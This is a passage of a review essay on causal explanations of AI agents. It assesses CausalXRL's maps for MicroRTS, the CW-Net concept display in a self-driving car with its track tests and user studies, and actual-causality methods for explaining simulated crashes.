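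The team also tested a counterfactual implied by the map, that giving blue more heavy units would leave red with fewer. They simulated the change and saw a blue heavy unit destroy a red one. But anyone who knew the rules would have expected this, because one hit from a heavy unit does exactly enough damage to destroy a healthy one. It would be more informative to replay the same state many times, with an extra ranged unit in some runs and an extra heavy unit in others, and compare red's losses with the labels. MicroRTS needs little enough computing power for this, since Huang and colleagues trained their best agent in about 60 hours on one machine.

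### Common causes outside the map

The effect formula is valid only under conditional ignorability, the assumption that once the other counts are fixed, nothing else influences both the first count and the change in the second. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by stating that their concepts include all relevant state variables.

This is hard to accept for unit counts, because the agent's network also receives the position, health and current action of every unit, none of which the counts include. If blue builds ranged units when it holds a good position, and that position also helps it destroy red heavy units, the trees would attribute the effect of the position to the ranged units.

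The published algorithm even omits a common cause that is among the concepts. It predicts the change in red heavy units from every count except the current number of red heavy units, which limits how many red can lose. Suppose red loses a tenth of its heavy units between stored states whatever blue does, and blue builds ranged units only when red has many heavy ones. Red loses 1 heavy unit when it has ten and blue has ranged units on the board, and 0.2 when it has two and blue has no ranged units. Unless the number of red heavy units can be inferred from the other counts, comparing these cases gives the ranged units an effect of −0.8, although they had none.

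The program includes elapsed game time when it fits the trees. Without it, counts that tend to rise at the same stage of a game could appear to cause one another. The local display hides time and its arrows, which Zhang and colleagues say avoids misinterpretation, but this also keeps readers from seeing when the stage of the game explains most of a change.

BART also favours simple functions, which can lead it to understate the role of a common cause. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) reports that BART often beat competing methods in simulation studies of causal effects and never lagged far behind. However, *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2022) describes simulations in which BART could not handle common causes even in some simple cases. Its remedy is to give the model an extra input, an estimate of how likely the treatment was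 in each case. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) calls the problem well known and uses the same remedy. Zhang and colleagues mention a model of this kind in their definitions, but it does not appear in their algorithm.

The rules of MicroRTS offer a way to check the map, because they imply that some arrows must exist. For example, bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. When the team required the central 95% of effects to exclude zero, instead of the central 90%, five arrows disappeared from their example of a global map, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. This may be because these buildings rarely change in number, so the recordings contain little evidence of their effects, as with the missing arrow from workers to money in the marine-building exercise. At 99%, three more arrows disappeared,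 including both arrows between blue's ranged and heavy units, so the trade-off in the main example is among the less stable findings.

More recordings would not solve the problem of common causes, because nobody intervened in the games. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead perturb an agent's actions at random while it runs and measure how its total reward changes. From these interventions they fit a simpler causal model that should respond to interventions roughly as the full system does. They tested the method on tasks including pendulum control and robot table tennis. Random changes to actions do little harm in a simulator, but they would be hard to justify in a vehicle carrying passengers.

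### The cost of conditional-independence tests

Zhang and colleagues present their method as a faster alternative to conditional-independence tests, which check whether two variables remain related once others are fixed. The best-known method built on such tests, the PC algorithm, first connects every pair of variables. It then removes a connection whenever it finds a set of other variables that, once fixed, leaves the pair unrelated. For example, if the warehouse robot's planner sets a "return to dock" flag when the battery is low, the battery and the turn are unrelated once the flag is fixed, so the algorithm removes the direct connection between them.

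The algorithm does not know in advance which variables to fix, so it tries single ones, then pairs, then larger sets. *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles* (2024) puts the number of tests at roughly

n²(n − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 1)!

where n is the number of variables and d is the largest number of arrows into any one of them. With 14 variables, that is about 16,600 tests if d is 3 and about 233,000 if d is 5. CausalXRL would examine 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs.

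These figures overstate the work usually required. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) note in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that there is often much less work when the true graph has few arrows, since each removed connection leaves fewer sets to try. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) found an algorithm that needs fewer tests. They also proved that if s variables are all connected to one another and the tests cannot settle the direction of any arrow among them, every method of this type needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests. For s = 10 that is 1,013, and for s = 20 it is more than a million.

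In MicroRTS-Lite, a game with 14 features, CausalXRL built its global graph in 0.5 seconds. PC took 20.9 seconds, and FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, took 7.4. FCI was faster than PC in all four environments tested, even though it carries out extra steps after PC's, so the times may depend as much on the software and its settings as on the algorithms. An engineer builds the global graph once, before an operator needs it, and can usually wait 20 seconds. The saving would matter more for maps with many more nodes.

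The comparison also omits Yu and colleagues' method, which CausalXRL is meant to improve on. In that method, arrows always run from one step to the next, so each possible arrow needs only one test. Franquesa Monés and colleagues confirm that one test per pair is enough when the order of the variables is known. The marine-building exercise, with six variables and one action, would need 42 tests, far fewer than in the worst case that Zhang and colleagues cite against such methods.

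The slower methods also show where the data leave a connection uncertain, whereas CausalXRL either draws an arrow or leaves it out. Averin and colleagues explain that PC draws a connection without an arrowhead when the data do not determine its direction. FCI puts a circle at any end of a connection that the data leave undetermined, so a reader can see that a hidden common cause might explain the connection.

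### Predicting the agent's actions

Zhang and colleagues describe their maps as surrogates that should match the policy's behaviour over recorded games, and say that the maps do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. In their summary for general readers on the conference website, they make the stronger claim that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions in individual situations". Their accuracy test supports only the weaker claim.

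The researchers recorded 200 games or trials by trained agents and used local maps to predict the agents' actions. Each feature with an arrow into the action produced its own prediction, and the program averaged these predictions, giving each a weight based on the strength of its arrow. The researchers compared the results with those of a linear model and a single decision tree.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
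|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree on the simplest task and had its largest lead, 5.7 percentage points, on MicroRTS-Lite. The map's arrows may not be the reason for that lead, because each of CausalXRL's predictions comes from an ensemble of many trees, which can fit patterns that a single tree misses. An ensemble that used all the features and ignored the map would have been a better comparison.

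The team's stated criterion is that the features with arrows into the action should contain enough information to predict it. However, the models also received features that the global map did not identify as causes, so the test does not show that the features with arrows were enough on their own. The team also kept only cases in which the map had an arrow into the action, so the published accuracy does not cover the others. The nodes in this test were the environments' original features and the agent's actions. The maps of unit counts have no node for an action, so the 86.0% does not measure their accuracy.

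### Eight experienced players

The team used the strategic maps in a study of eight people recruited through an email list for graduate students. All had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years, and they averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. They learned the rules of MicroRTS and passed a short quiz. They then watched a clip, wrote down the causal links they noticed, and compared those links with the global map.

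Next, the participants answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given state. One question described a board on which red was preparing to build heavy units, and listed eight plans blue might follow. Each participant answered one question with a local map and a different one without it. All eight participants answered correctly with the map, compared with four without it.

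Four people did better with the map and nobody did worse. If the two displays were equally useful, all four differences would favor the same display one time in eight by chance. Zhang and colleagues call the result exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparison.

The displays also differed in more than one way. Participants without the map could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Those given the map could not look back. Averin and colleagues warn that SHAP values reflect correlations and can rank a consequence above a cause, so the values may have misled participants. A third group given no explanation would have shown whether the map helped or the SHAP values hurt.

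Participants rated the maps on five-point scales.

| Statement | Global map | Local map |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfied me | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| Confident that the agents will act as explained | – | 4.38 |
| Can anticipate the agents' next moves | – | 4.00 |
| Explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | – | 4.75 |

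Zhang and colleagues write that the global map explained less well because its arrows do not show their effects. One participant thought leaving the effects out was sensible, because a combined figure can mislead when an effect varies between situations. But the participant added that users might still want an overall impression of the effect's direction.

The two negative arrows between blue's ranged and heavy units, which looked contradictory, at first confused the same participant. After the experimenter explained them, the participant understood that they showed a trade-off in production. The diagram makes this harder to see because it combines two moments. Each arrow runs from a count now to a change in the other count by the next stored state, so a version with separate nodes for each moment would have no loop. An operator who had to decide within seconds would not have an experimenter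 to explain the arrows.

The last three statements in the table are the study's only measure of trust. The study has no equivalent ratings for the SHAP display, so the scores are not evidence that the maps raised trust. Madumal and colleagues did compare groups and found no significant difference in trust. The eight players also did not have to accept or overrule any of the agent's moves. The interface replays stored games, with a slider for moving through time and a board that users can edit. A local map needs only trees that the program has already fitted, so it could probably appear during a live game, but the team did not test this.

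They did not plant a fault for the players to find, either. The experts' choice of nodes limits which faults a causal map can reveal. Huang and colleagues trained their agents on one game map, always starting from the top-left corner. If such an agent played well only from that corner, a causal map of unit counts would have no node for the weakness, and an experienced player could still find its arrows sensible.

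## A self-driving car that shows the concepts it plans with

The StarCraft II and MicroRTS agents played without their maps, so deleting the maps would not have changed any moves. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) instead put the nodes of the explanation inside the system, so that the decision has to pass through them. The researchers, mostly from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, ran their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), on a real car with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car does something dangerous.

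The nodes are concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a dashboard shows a percentage for each one while the car drives. The design follows concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts from the input and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. This means nobody has to work out afterwards which concepts played a part, as they would with an ordinary network. However, each number may still measure something other than the concept on its label.

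### Choosing among 146 trajectories

The car's perception module turns sensor data into a description of the scene and the objects in it. From that description, the planner works out a trajectory for the control module to follow. It takes four steps:

1. A generator proposes 143 smooth trajectories towards points along the route.
2. A scene encoder, H, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h. Its designers trained it to predict how road users will move, and it adds three more trajectories for the car.
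3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each of the 146 trajectories. For trajectory τᵢ, the result is a list of numbers zᵢ.
4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a score. The more a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do in that situation, the higher its score.

The car follows the trajectory with the highest score:

τ̂ = arg max R(E(h, τ))

The planner learned its scores from 80 hours of driving by human experts. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

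CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the fourth. A concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into cᵢ, a list with one number per concept. A new reward layer, R′, then computes the score from cᵢ alone:

τ̂ = arg max R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The team trained versions of CW-Net on two datasets with different concepts.

| Training data | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 500,000 scenarios | Turning left; turning right; going straight; stopped; slow; approaching a stopped vehicle (ASV); at an intersection; within 3 metres of another vehicle (CLOSE) |
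| 3 million scenarios | Slow; stopped; fast; near a stop sign; near a traffic light; at an intersection; near a pedestrian (PEDESTRIAN); following a vehicle; near a cyclist (BIKE); in a passenger pickup and drop-off zone |

Training leaves the generator and both encoders as they were and adjusts only C and R′. It reduces the average of two losses, which are measures of error:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

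The concept loss penalises C for getting the labels wrong. If a yes-or-no concept is present, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that C gives it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The trajectory loss similarly penalises R′ for giving a low probability to the trajectory the original planner chose. R′ therefore learns to copy the planner, including its mistakes, rather than to drive like the human experts.

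CW-Net copies the planner closely. On nuPlan, a large benchmark for driving planners, results with and without CW-Net differed by less than 1%. Both versions did worst when starting from a standstill, covering about 74% of the distance a human driver covered and avoiding collisions in about 81% of cases. The 1% is the difference between CW-Net and the planner it was copying, although *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, describes it as the difference between CW-Net and "top autonomous driving algorithms".

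Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the layer that ranks the trajectories takes only the concept values as input. In a causal map of the planner, every path from the scene to the choice would run through the concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny believes this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations".

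The design allows for an arrow from BIKE to the decision but doesn't guarantee that BIKE affects it, because training might produce an R′ that doesn't use BIKE. The dashboard shows concept values only for the chosen trajectory, so a driver can see that it scored high on "stopped" but not how its values differed from those of the 145 rejected trajectories.

### Three stops on a private track

The team first tested CW-Net on a private track. They set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something surprising. The safety drivers thought aloud, so the researchers could record what the drivers believed before and after considering the display.

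The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high value for CLOSE, and vehicles were parked nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The CLOSE value fell and the car drove off.

This fits the display's explanation, but moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the pickup zone. The model in this test came from the smaller dataset, which has no concept for pickup zones, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's guess even if the guess had been right.

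A larger problem is that the car did not use the concepts to choose its trajectory in this test. Kenny and colleagues used an alternative version in which the original reward layer drives the car and the concept classifier runs in parallel on the same zᵢ. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. Its CLOSE value is like the warehouse robot's lamp, because forcing it to zero would have changed the display without moving the car.

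According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the team says on its project page that drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities. The team compared CLOSE with the car's speed across 5,545 measurements. It later used these track data to set the threshold for CLOSE at 94%, so a driver who assumed that a reading of 80% meant the car was about to stop could easily have been wrong.

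At another spot, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for ASV, "approaching stopped vehicle", peaked shortly before the car stopped, even though there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and ASV value followed almost the same course as before. The researchers aligned the two runs in time and measured the distance between the curves, which was 7.37 for ASV and 1.6 for speed. The average for random events was more than 200.

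Removing the cone was an intervention that showed the driver's explanation was wrong. It is weaker evidence for the display's explanation, because the car would also have stopped again if the cause were anything else besides the cone. The team adds that the car tended to slow down whenever ASV rose above 50%, which happened 50 times across the tests. But a planner about to stop for some other reason might also produce high ASV values, since the training scenarios with that label involve a lot of braking.

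Tomov writes that the display helped the researchers understand and eventually resolve the fault. The display explains why the car stopped, but his account does not identify what in the scene raised the ASV value, so it leaves unexplained why the network treated an empty road like one with a stopped vehicle on it.

The third event came from planned tests with a cyclist. The driver approached the cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped safely every time, but the BIKE value stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed the low value and became more cautious, switching on self-driving at lower speeds in a second round of 23 tests.

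A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because a separate safety system brakes when a collision is imminent.

From the outside, the car appeared to stop for cyclists. The driver used the display to decide how far to rely on the car, and rightly relied on it less. However, this is a single case, and no driver repeated the tests without the display, so some of the change in speed may have come from practice or from growing unease about driving at a cyclist.

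### Causes outside the display

The cyclist test can be written as a small structural causal model. Let P = 1 if the planner brakes, B = 1 if the backup system brakes, and S = 1 if the car stops. Then

S = max(P, B)

This is the same equation as the warehouse robot's rule for turning back. In the cyclist test, P was 0 and B was 1. The concepts on the dashboard all lead to P, and none of its nodes represents B. A stop looks the same to the driver whichever system caused it, so the driver had to infer that something was wrong from a low BIKE value next to a visible cyclist. A light showing that the backup system had braked would have been more direct and required no interpretation of the neural network.

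The display revealed only that the BIKE value was low. MIT News writes that the explanations revealed the planner's faulty configuration, but a low value could also have meant that the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists while the planner handled them well. The Rundown more accurately reports that the display helped make the driver cautious and that investigators established the full cause afterwards.

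The display also leaves out the trajectory generator. If the generator offers only bad trajectories, the best-scoring one will still be bad, and the concept values will describe it without showing that there was no better option. The researchers encountered this problem in a fourth surprising stop, which they excluded from their analysis after finding that the generator had failed. The display had again pointed to ASV, which seemed to explain the stop, as it had beside the cone, but was not the cause.

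More elaborate planners do more computation before scoring begins. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe TreeIRL, a related Motional planner that they tested over more than 500 miles of driving in the Las Vegas area. Its tree search explores many possible sequences of actions to find a set of promising and safe trajectories, and a learned score then selects the most human-like one. If engineers replaced only that score with CW-Net, the display would explain the final selection but not why the search had discarded other options.

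### What a concept value can contain

Even on the path that CW-Net covers, a number that drives the decision may not match its label. Researchers who study concept bottlenecks use the term "leakage" when a concept's value carries information from outside the concept and the final layer learns to use it.

Suppose C gives BIKE a probability of 0.2% for one trajectory and 0.9% for another. A driver would read both as "no cyclist". But R′ receives the raw scores behind the percentages, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −6.2 and −4.7. If BIKE's raw score happened to be slightly higher for trajectories that brake hard, R′ could learn to use that difference when choosing between braking and driving on. BIKE would then influence the decision on an empty road, even though the display showed a value near zero.

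CW-Net probably leaks. Many of the 146 trajectories go straight ahead at similar speeds, and one may pass a little closer to an obstacle than another. Labels such as "slow" and "at an intersection" apply equally to both. If the concept values contained nothing beyond the labels, R′ could not choose between them. Yet on scenarios held out of training, the ranking was 94% to 95% accurate, which appears to mean that R′ chose the same trajectory as the original planner that often. R′ has no input except the eight or ten concept values, so they must carry the information it needs to do this.

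The classifier's results on the same kind of data also suggest that the labels describe the numbers poorly. Across all concepts, Kenny and colleagues report a mean precision of 23% (the share of flagged cases in which the concept was present) and a mean recall of 77% (the share of real cases that the classifier flagged). The mean F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier, is 0.31. Results vary widely between concepts.

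| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (larger dataset) | 73% | 93% | 0.82 | 83% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle (ASV) | 20% | 89% | 0.33 | 55% |
| Close to another vehicle (CLOSE) | 10% | 81% | 0.17 | 45% |
| Near a pedestrian (PEDESTRIAN) | 3% | 84% | 0.07 | 44% |
| Near a cyclist (BIKE) | 0% | 42% | 0.00 | 21% |

Accuracy, shown in the last column, normally means the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. Here, the figure for every yes-or-no concept equals the average of its precision and recall, to within rounding. The paper's mean accuracy of 54% is therefore probably not the share of correct readings, and it can't be compared with the accuracy of other classifiers. Either way, the results do not support MIT News's claim that the large training dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

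An ASV reading can have low precision and still be faithful, because a planner that brakes on a false reading is still braking because of that reading. Kenny and colleagues make this reasonable argument about the traffic cone. But it assumes that the number stands for "approaching stopped vehicle" inside the planner, and the usual evidence for that would be a match between the readings and real stopped vehicles. When four out of five flagged scenarios do not show the car approaching a stopped vehicle, the number seems to respond to something broader, such as any scene in which human drivers tend to brake. The reading would then explain only that the car stopped because the scene looked like one of those, which is much less informative.

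Kenny and colleagues accept that the network may not have learned to separate some of the concepts. They expect better-trained planners to separate concepts well without help, and so think the problem is unlikely to affect most companies' flagship models. They also argue that a poorly detected concept is often particularly useful because it can reveal why a car fails. For example, if CW-Net cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, this might explain why the car fails to stop and point engineers to a shortage of traffic lights in the training data.

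The first reply is a prediction about systems that the team did not test. The cyclist test supports the second reply, since the low BIKE value pointed to a real gap in the planner. However, this argument works better for an engineer, who can check the configuration to find out whether the planner or the classifier is at fault, than for a driver, who has only the percentage.

The argument also covers missed detections better than false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the scenarios where BIKE was flagged had a cyclist nearby. If one of these false alarms had happened during the track test, the driver would have seen a high BIKE value next to a real cyclist and might well have driven faster, while the planner was still choosing trajectories that led to a collision.

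These problems would be fairly easy to test for, because the concept values are just numbers in a program. Engineers could take the recording of the stop beside the cone, hold ASV at a low value for all 146 trajectories, and rerun the ranking. If R′ still ranked stopping first, ASV was not needed for the decision. Kenny and colleagues' account of the event does not include this test. Engineers could also train a version of CW-Net on shuffled labels, so that "close to cyclist" marks a random set of scenarios. If that version copied the planner equally well, the concept values would be providing the information R′ needs regardless of their names.

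### Replays for experts and non-experts

Kenny and colleagues turned the three track events into an online survey to find out whether other people would react as the safety drivers had. Nine drivers and engineers from Motional took part, along with 30 members of the public recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

Participants watched a video of each event without the explanation. They chose which of two possible reasons for the car's behaviour was closer to what they believed, and predicted what the car would do if something were different. They rated their confidence in each answer and explained their prediction in their own words. Then they watched the video again with the concept values on screen and answered the same questions.

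The explanations improved the mental models of 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts, meaning that these people switched from the wrong reason to the right one, became more confident in the right one, or became less confident in the wrong one. In both groups, people whose mental models improved also tended to make better predictions. The researchers used the language model GPT-5 to judge which of each person's two written answers was closer to the true reason. For the non-experts, it chose the later answer far more often than chance would explain.

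These results show that people can read the display and that it changes their minds, but they are weaker evidence that it leads them to the right answer. There was no control group, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they had seen the video twice or because the new information suggested that their first answer was wrong. The obvious guess was also wrong for these events, so anything that made participants doubt it would have counted as an improvement.

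The answer key is also a problem. The correct reason for the cyclist event came from a separate analysis of the planner, but the correct reasons for the parked vehicles and the cone came largely from the concept readings themselves, with support from moving the car and removing the cone. Participants who repeated what the display showed were therefore bound to score well on those two events, even if leakage had made the readings misleading.

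### Freezing the scene and asking

A larger study did have a control group. It used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley described in 1995, to measure how well people follow a changing situation. The researcher freezes the scene, asks questions about it and compares the answers with what was happening. Asking during the freeze tests what people know at that moment rather than what they can piece together later. SAGAT has three types of question, and in this study the perception questions were about what inputs the car was using, the comprehension questions were about why it was behaving as it was, and the projection questions were about what it would do if something changed.

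The clips came from several hours of driving on public roads in Las Vegas. For each of three concepts, the team chose two clips in which the car's behaviour was surprising and two in which it was not. They had planned to include BIKE but came across no cyclists, so they used PEDESTRIAN instead. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six two-option questions, four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection. Of the 99 people whose answers counted, 51 had seen the concept values and 48 had seen the car's speed and steering instead, to give them a similar amount of information to take in.

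The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Positive values favour the concept display.

| Question type | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.290 | 0.085 |
| Comprehension | 0.996 | −0.514 |
| Projection | 0.606 | −0.142 |

All three differences for surprising events were statistically significant. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 1.290 would mean that a random person with the concept display had an 82% chance of outscoring a random person without it. A d of 0.606 would mean a 67% chance.

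The largest effect is the least surprising, because the concept display almost contains the answer to a question about what inputs the car is using, whereas speed and steering do not. Projection improved least, though it matters most to somebody who may have to take over. The true effect on projection could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0.

For safety, a human drove the car in all the public-road recordings while CW-Net ran in the background. The team then selected moments when the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour on the track, such as waiting next to parked vehicles. Participants were therefore explaining stops that the human driver had made, which the concept values could not have caused. This means the study cannot show that the display helps people find the real cause of a car's behaviour. It does show that people can combine the readings with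 a video of a busy street and give the answers the researchers considered correct.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not harm situational awareness in unsurprising situations. None of the three differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run several tests. But the d of −0.514 for comprehension is not small. With groups of this size, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, so it would have counted as a significant loss without the correction. False alarms could be one reason, since a display that shows "approaching stopped vehicle" during an ordinary manoeuvre misleads people about why the car is doing what it does. Most driving is unsurprising, so a larger study should check this result before drivers use the display.

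The team did not compare CW-Net with any other method of explanation. They write that they knew of no other planner of this type with interpretable concepts built in, and that they wanted a general comparison between concept-based explanations and none. But they had already built a suitable alternative, the parallel version they used for the parked vehicles. One group could have watched a car driven by CW-Net and another a car with the parallel version, with the same concepts shown on both dashboards. If both groups had predicted the car's behaviour equally well, the benefit to drivers would have come from seeing the concepts, not from making the car's decisions depend on them.

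## Finding what caused one driving decision or crash

CW-Net shows its concept values while the car is driving. After a crash, investigators have the narrower task of finding what caused it.

Failure statistics cannot show what caused one particular decision or crash. The warehouse robot turned back on 145 trips, and its battery was low on 100 of them. If we know only that the robot turned back, there is a 69% chance that its battery was low. A longer log would make that percentage more precise, but it would not show whether this turn was one of the 45 with a charged battery and a blocked aisle. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for car crashes. Most causal methods use past cases to predict future ones, whereas the study of actual causes looks back at one event, which may be too rare to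 have useful statistics.

### Causes that the outcome did not need

The simplest test for an actual cause is the "but-for" test used by lawyers. An event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) applies this test to a collision between an overtaking car and a car accelerating towards it. The crash needed both drivers' actions, so both actions are causes.

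The test fails on the five trips when the robot had both a low battery and a blocked aisle. Either fault was enough by itself, so the test finds no cause.

The but-for test also fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the planner in the cyclist test had braked and the emergency system had stayed idle. If the planner had not braked, the emergency system would have stopped the car. Under the but-for test, the planner therefore did not cause the stop, although it did all the braking.

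The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases, and Halpern later modified it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the modified version, which works as follows:

1. Take an outcome that occurred and one or more factors that were present.
2. Choose some other variables, or none, and hold them at the values they actually had.
3. Force the factors to different values and check whether the outcome still occurs.
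4. If it does not, and no smaller group of those factors would have been enough, the group is an actual cause.

In the braking example, we hold the emergency system at "did not brake" and remove the planner's braking. The car no longer stops, since S = max(0, 0) = 0, so the planner's braking is an actual cause. For the robot with two faults, changing the battery alone never changes T, because the aisle can only be held at its actual value, "blocked". Changing both gives T = max(0, 0) = 0, so the battery and the aisle together are the actual cause.

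Hana Chockler and Halpern added a scale. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. When the robot has both faults, the turn depends on the battery only after someone clears the aisle. That is one change, so k = 1 and the battery scores 1/2. The same reasoning gives the aisle 1/2.

| Trip | Low battery | Blocked aisle | Lit lamp |
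|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, clear aisle | 1 | – | 0 |
| Charged battery, blocked aisle | – | 1 | – |
| Low battery, blocked aisle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

More than one cause can score 1, so these scores are not shares of the blame. If the robot turned back only when both conditions held, fixing either one would have let it go on, so each condition would score 1. The two drivers in the collision would also score 1 each.

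### The obstacles behind a crash

Khen Elimelech's group at King's College London applied these definitions to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with round obstacles. Their causal map has a node for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it has been removed. An arrow runs from each node to a single outcome, which is 1 if the same crash happens again. The simulator takes the place of a written equation for the outcome. The researchers remove some obstacles and run the car again to see whether the crash recurs, without looking inside the network.

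Elimelech and colleagues found that explaining a moving car's crash requires some rules that earlier work on image classifiers did not need. An obstacle can be part of the explanation only if the car's sensor detected it before the crash. When they remove the other obstacles, the car must still have the same type of crash, which here means that it hits the same obstacle. In one of their examples, the car hits a different obstacle after they remove one, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. They keep the shape of the track fixed throughout.

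An explanation is then a set of obstacles that produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track, with none to spare. To be sure of finding the smallest one, a program can try every combination of the obstacles the car saw, but each extra obstacle doubles the number of simulations. The group's faster method uses responsibility to decide what to try first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles from the crash scene and record which removals change the crash.
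2. Discard any recorded group that contains a smaller one. Score each obstacle 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it.
3. Start from an empty track and put the obstacles back, highest score first, until the same crash happens.
4. If a smaller explanation is wanted, try every combination of the obstacles put back so far.

They tested this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator, with eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulations and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation. Scoring took 100 simulations in the guided searches without step 4 and 200 in those with it.

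| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Guided, without step 4 | Guided, with step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 105 (5) | 237 (2) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 105 (5.5) | 342 (2.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 109 (9) | 335 (3) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 109 (9.5) | 399 (3) |

With 15 obstacles, the full guided search found equally small explanations with about a third as many simulations as trying everything. With six or nine obstacles, it needed more. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reports the team's claim that the search takes "orders of magnitude" less computing. The largest saving in these results is about tenfold, and it applies only to the version without step 4.

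That version explains very little, because an explanation with 9.5 obstacles is close to a list of everything the car saw. A median of 1,152 combinations implies that the car had seen 8 obstacles in one of the two middle cases and 11 in the other, an average of 9.5.

The comparison also overstates the guided search's advantage, because the baseline keeps trying combinations after it has found an answer. A program could instead try single obstacles, then pairs, then groups of three, and stop at the first success. For a crash with 11 visible obstacles and an explanation that involves three of them, this would take at most 11 + 55 + 165 = 231 simulations, well below 399.

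Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) used this stronger baseline in their follow-up paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They also point out that a set of obstacles that can reproduce a crash may not show how to prevent it. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car hit obstacle 6, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does. They call such a pair a necessary explanation.

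The new tests used 100 generated crashes on each of 15 tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had seen. The search could not remove the obstacle the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash. The guided search needed fewer simulations in every setting, with reductions of 22% to 78% in LiteRacer but only 5% to 28% in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator.

Yaacov and colleagues then used the explanations to look for a slightly altered scene in which the car avoids the crash. In LiteRacer, their method and random changes both found such a scene every time, but their method usually needed smaller changes. In MetaDrive, their method also succeeded more often than random changes or DeCaF, an existing technique that learns from earlier successes and failures.

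An engineer learns from this which obstacles led to the crash, but not whether the network misjudged a distance or steered too late. The obstacles are also stationary, but driving decisions usually depend on what other drivers are about to do.

### Alternative traffic futures

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems), described in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), explains a vehicle's manoeuvres among other moving vehicles. It needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop, not a fixed causal graph. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) traces the idea behind CEMA to a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and picking the features that correlate with the outcome across them.

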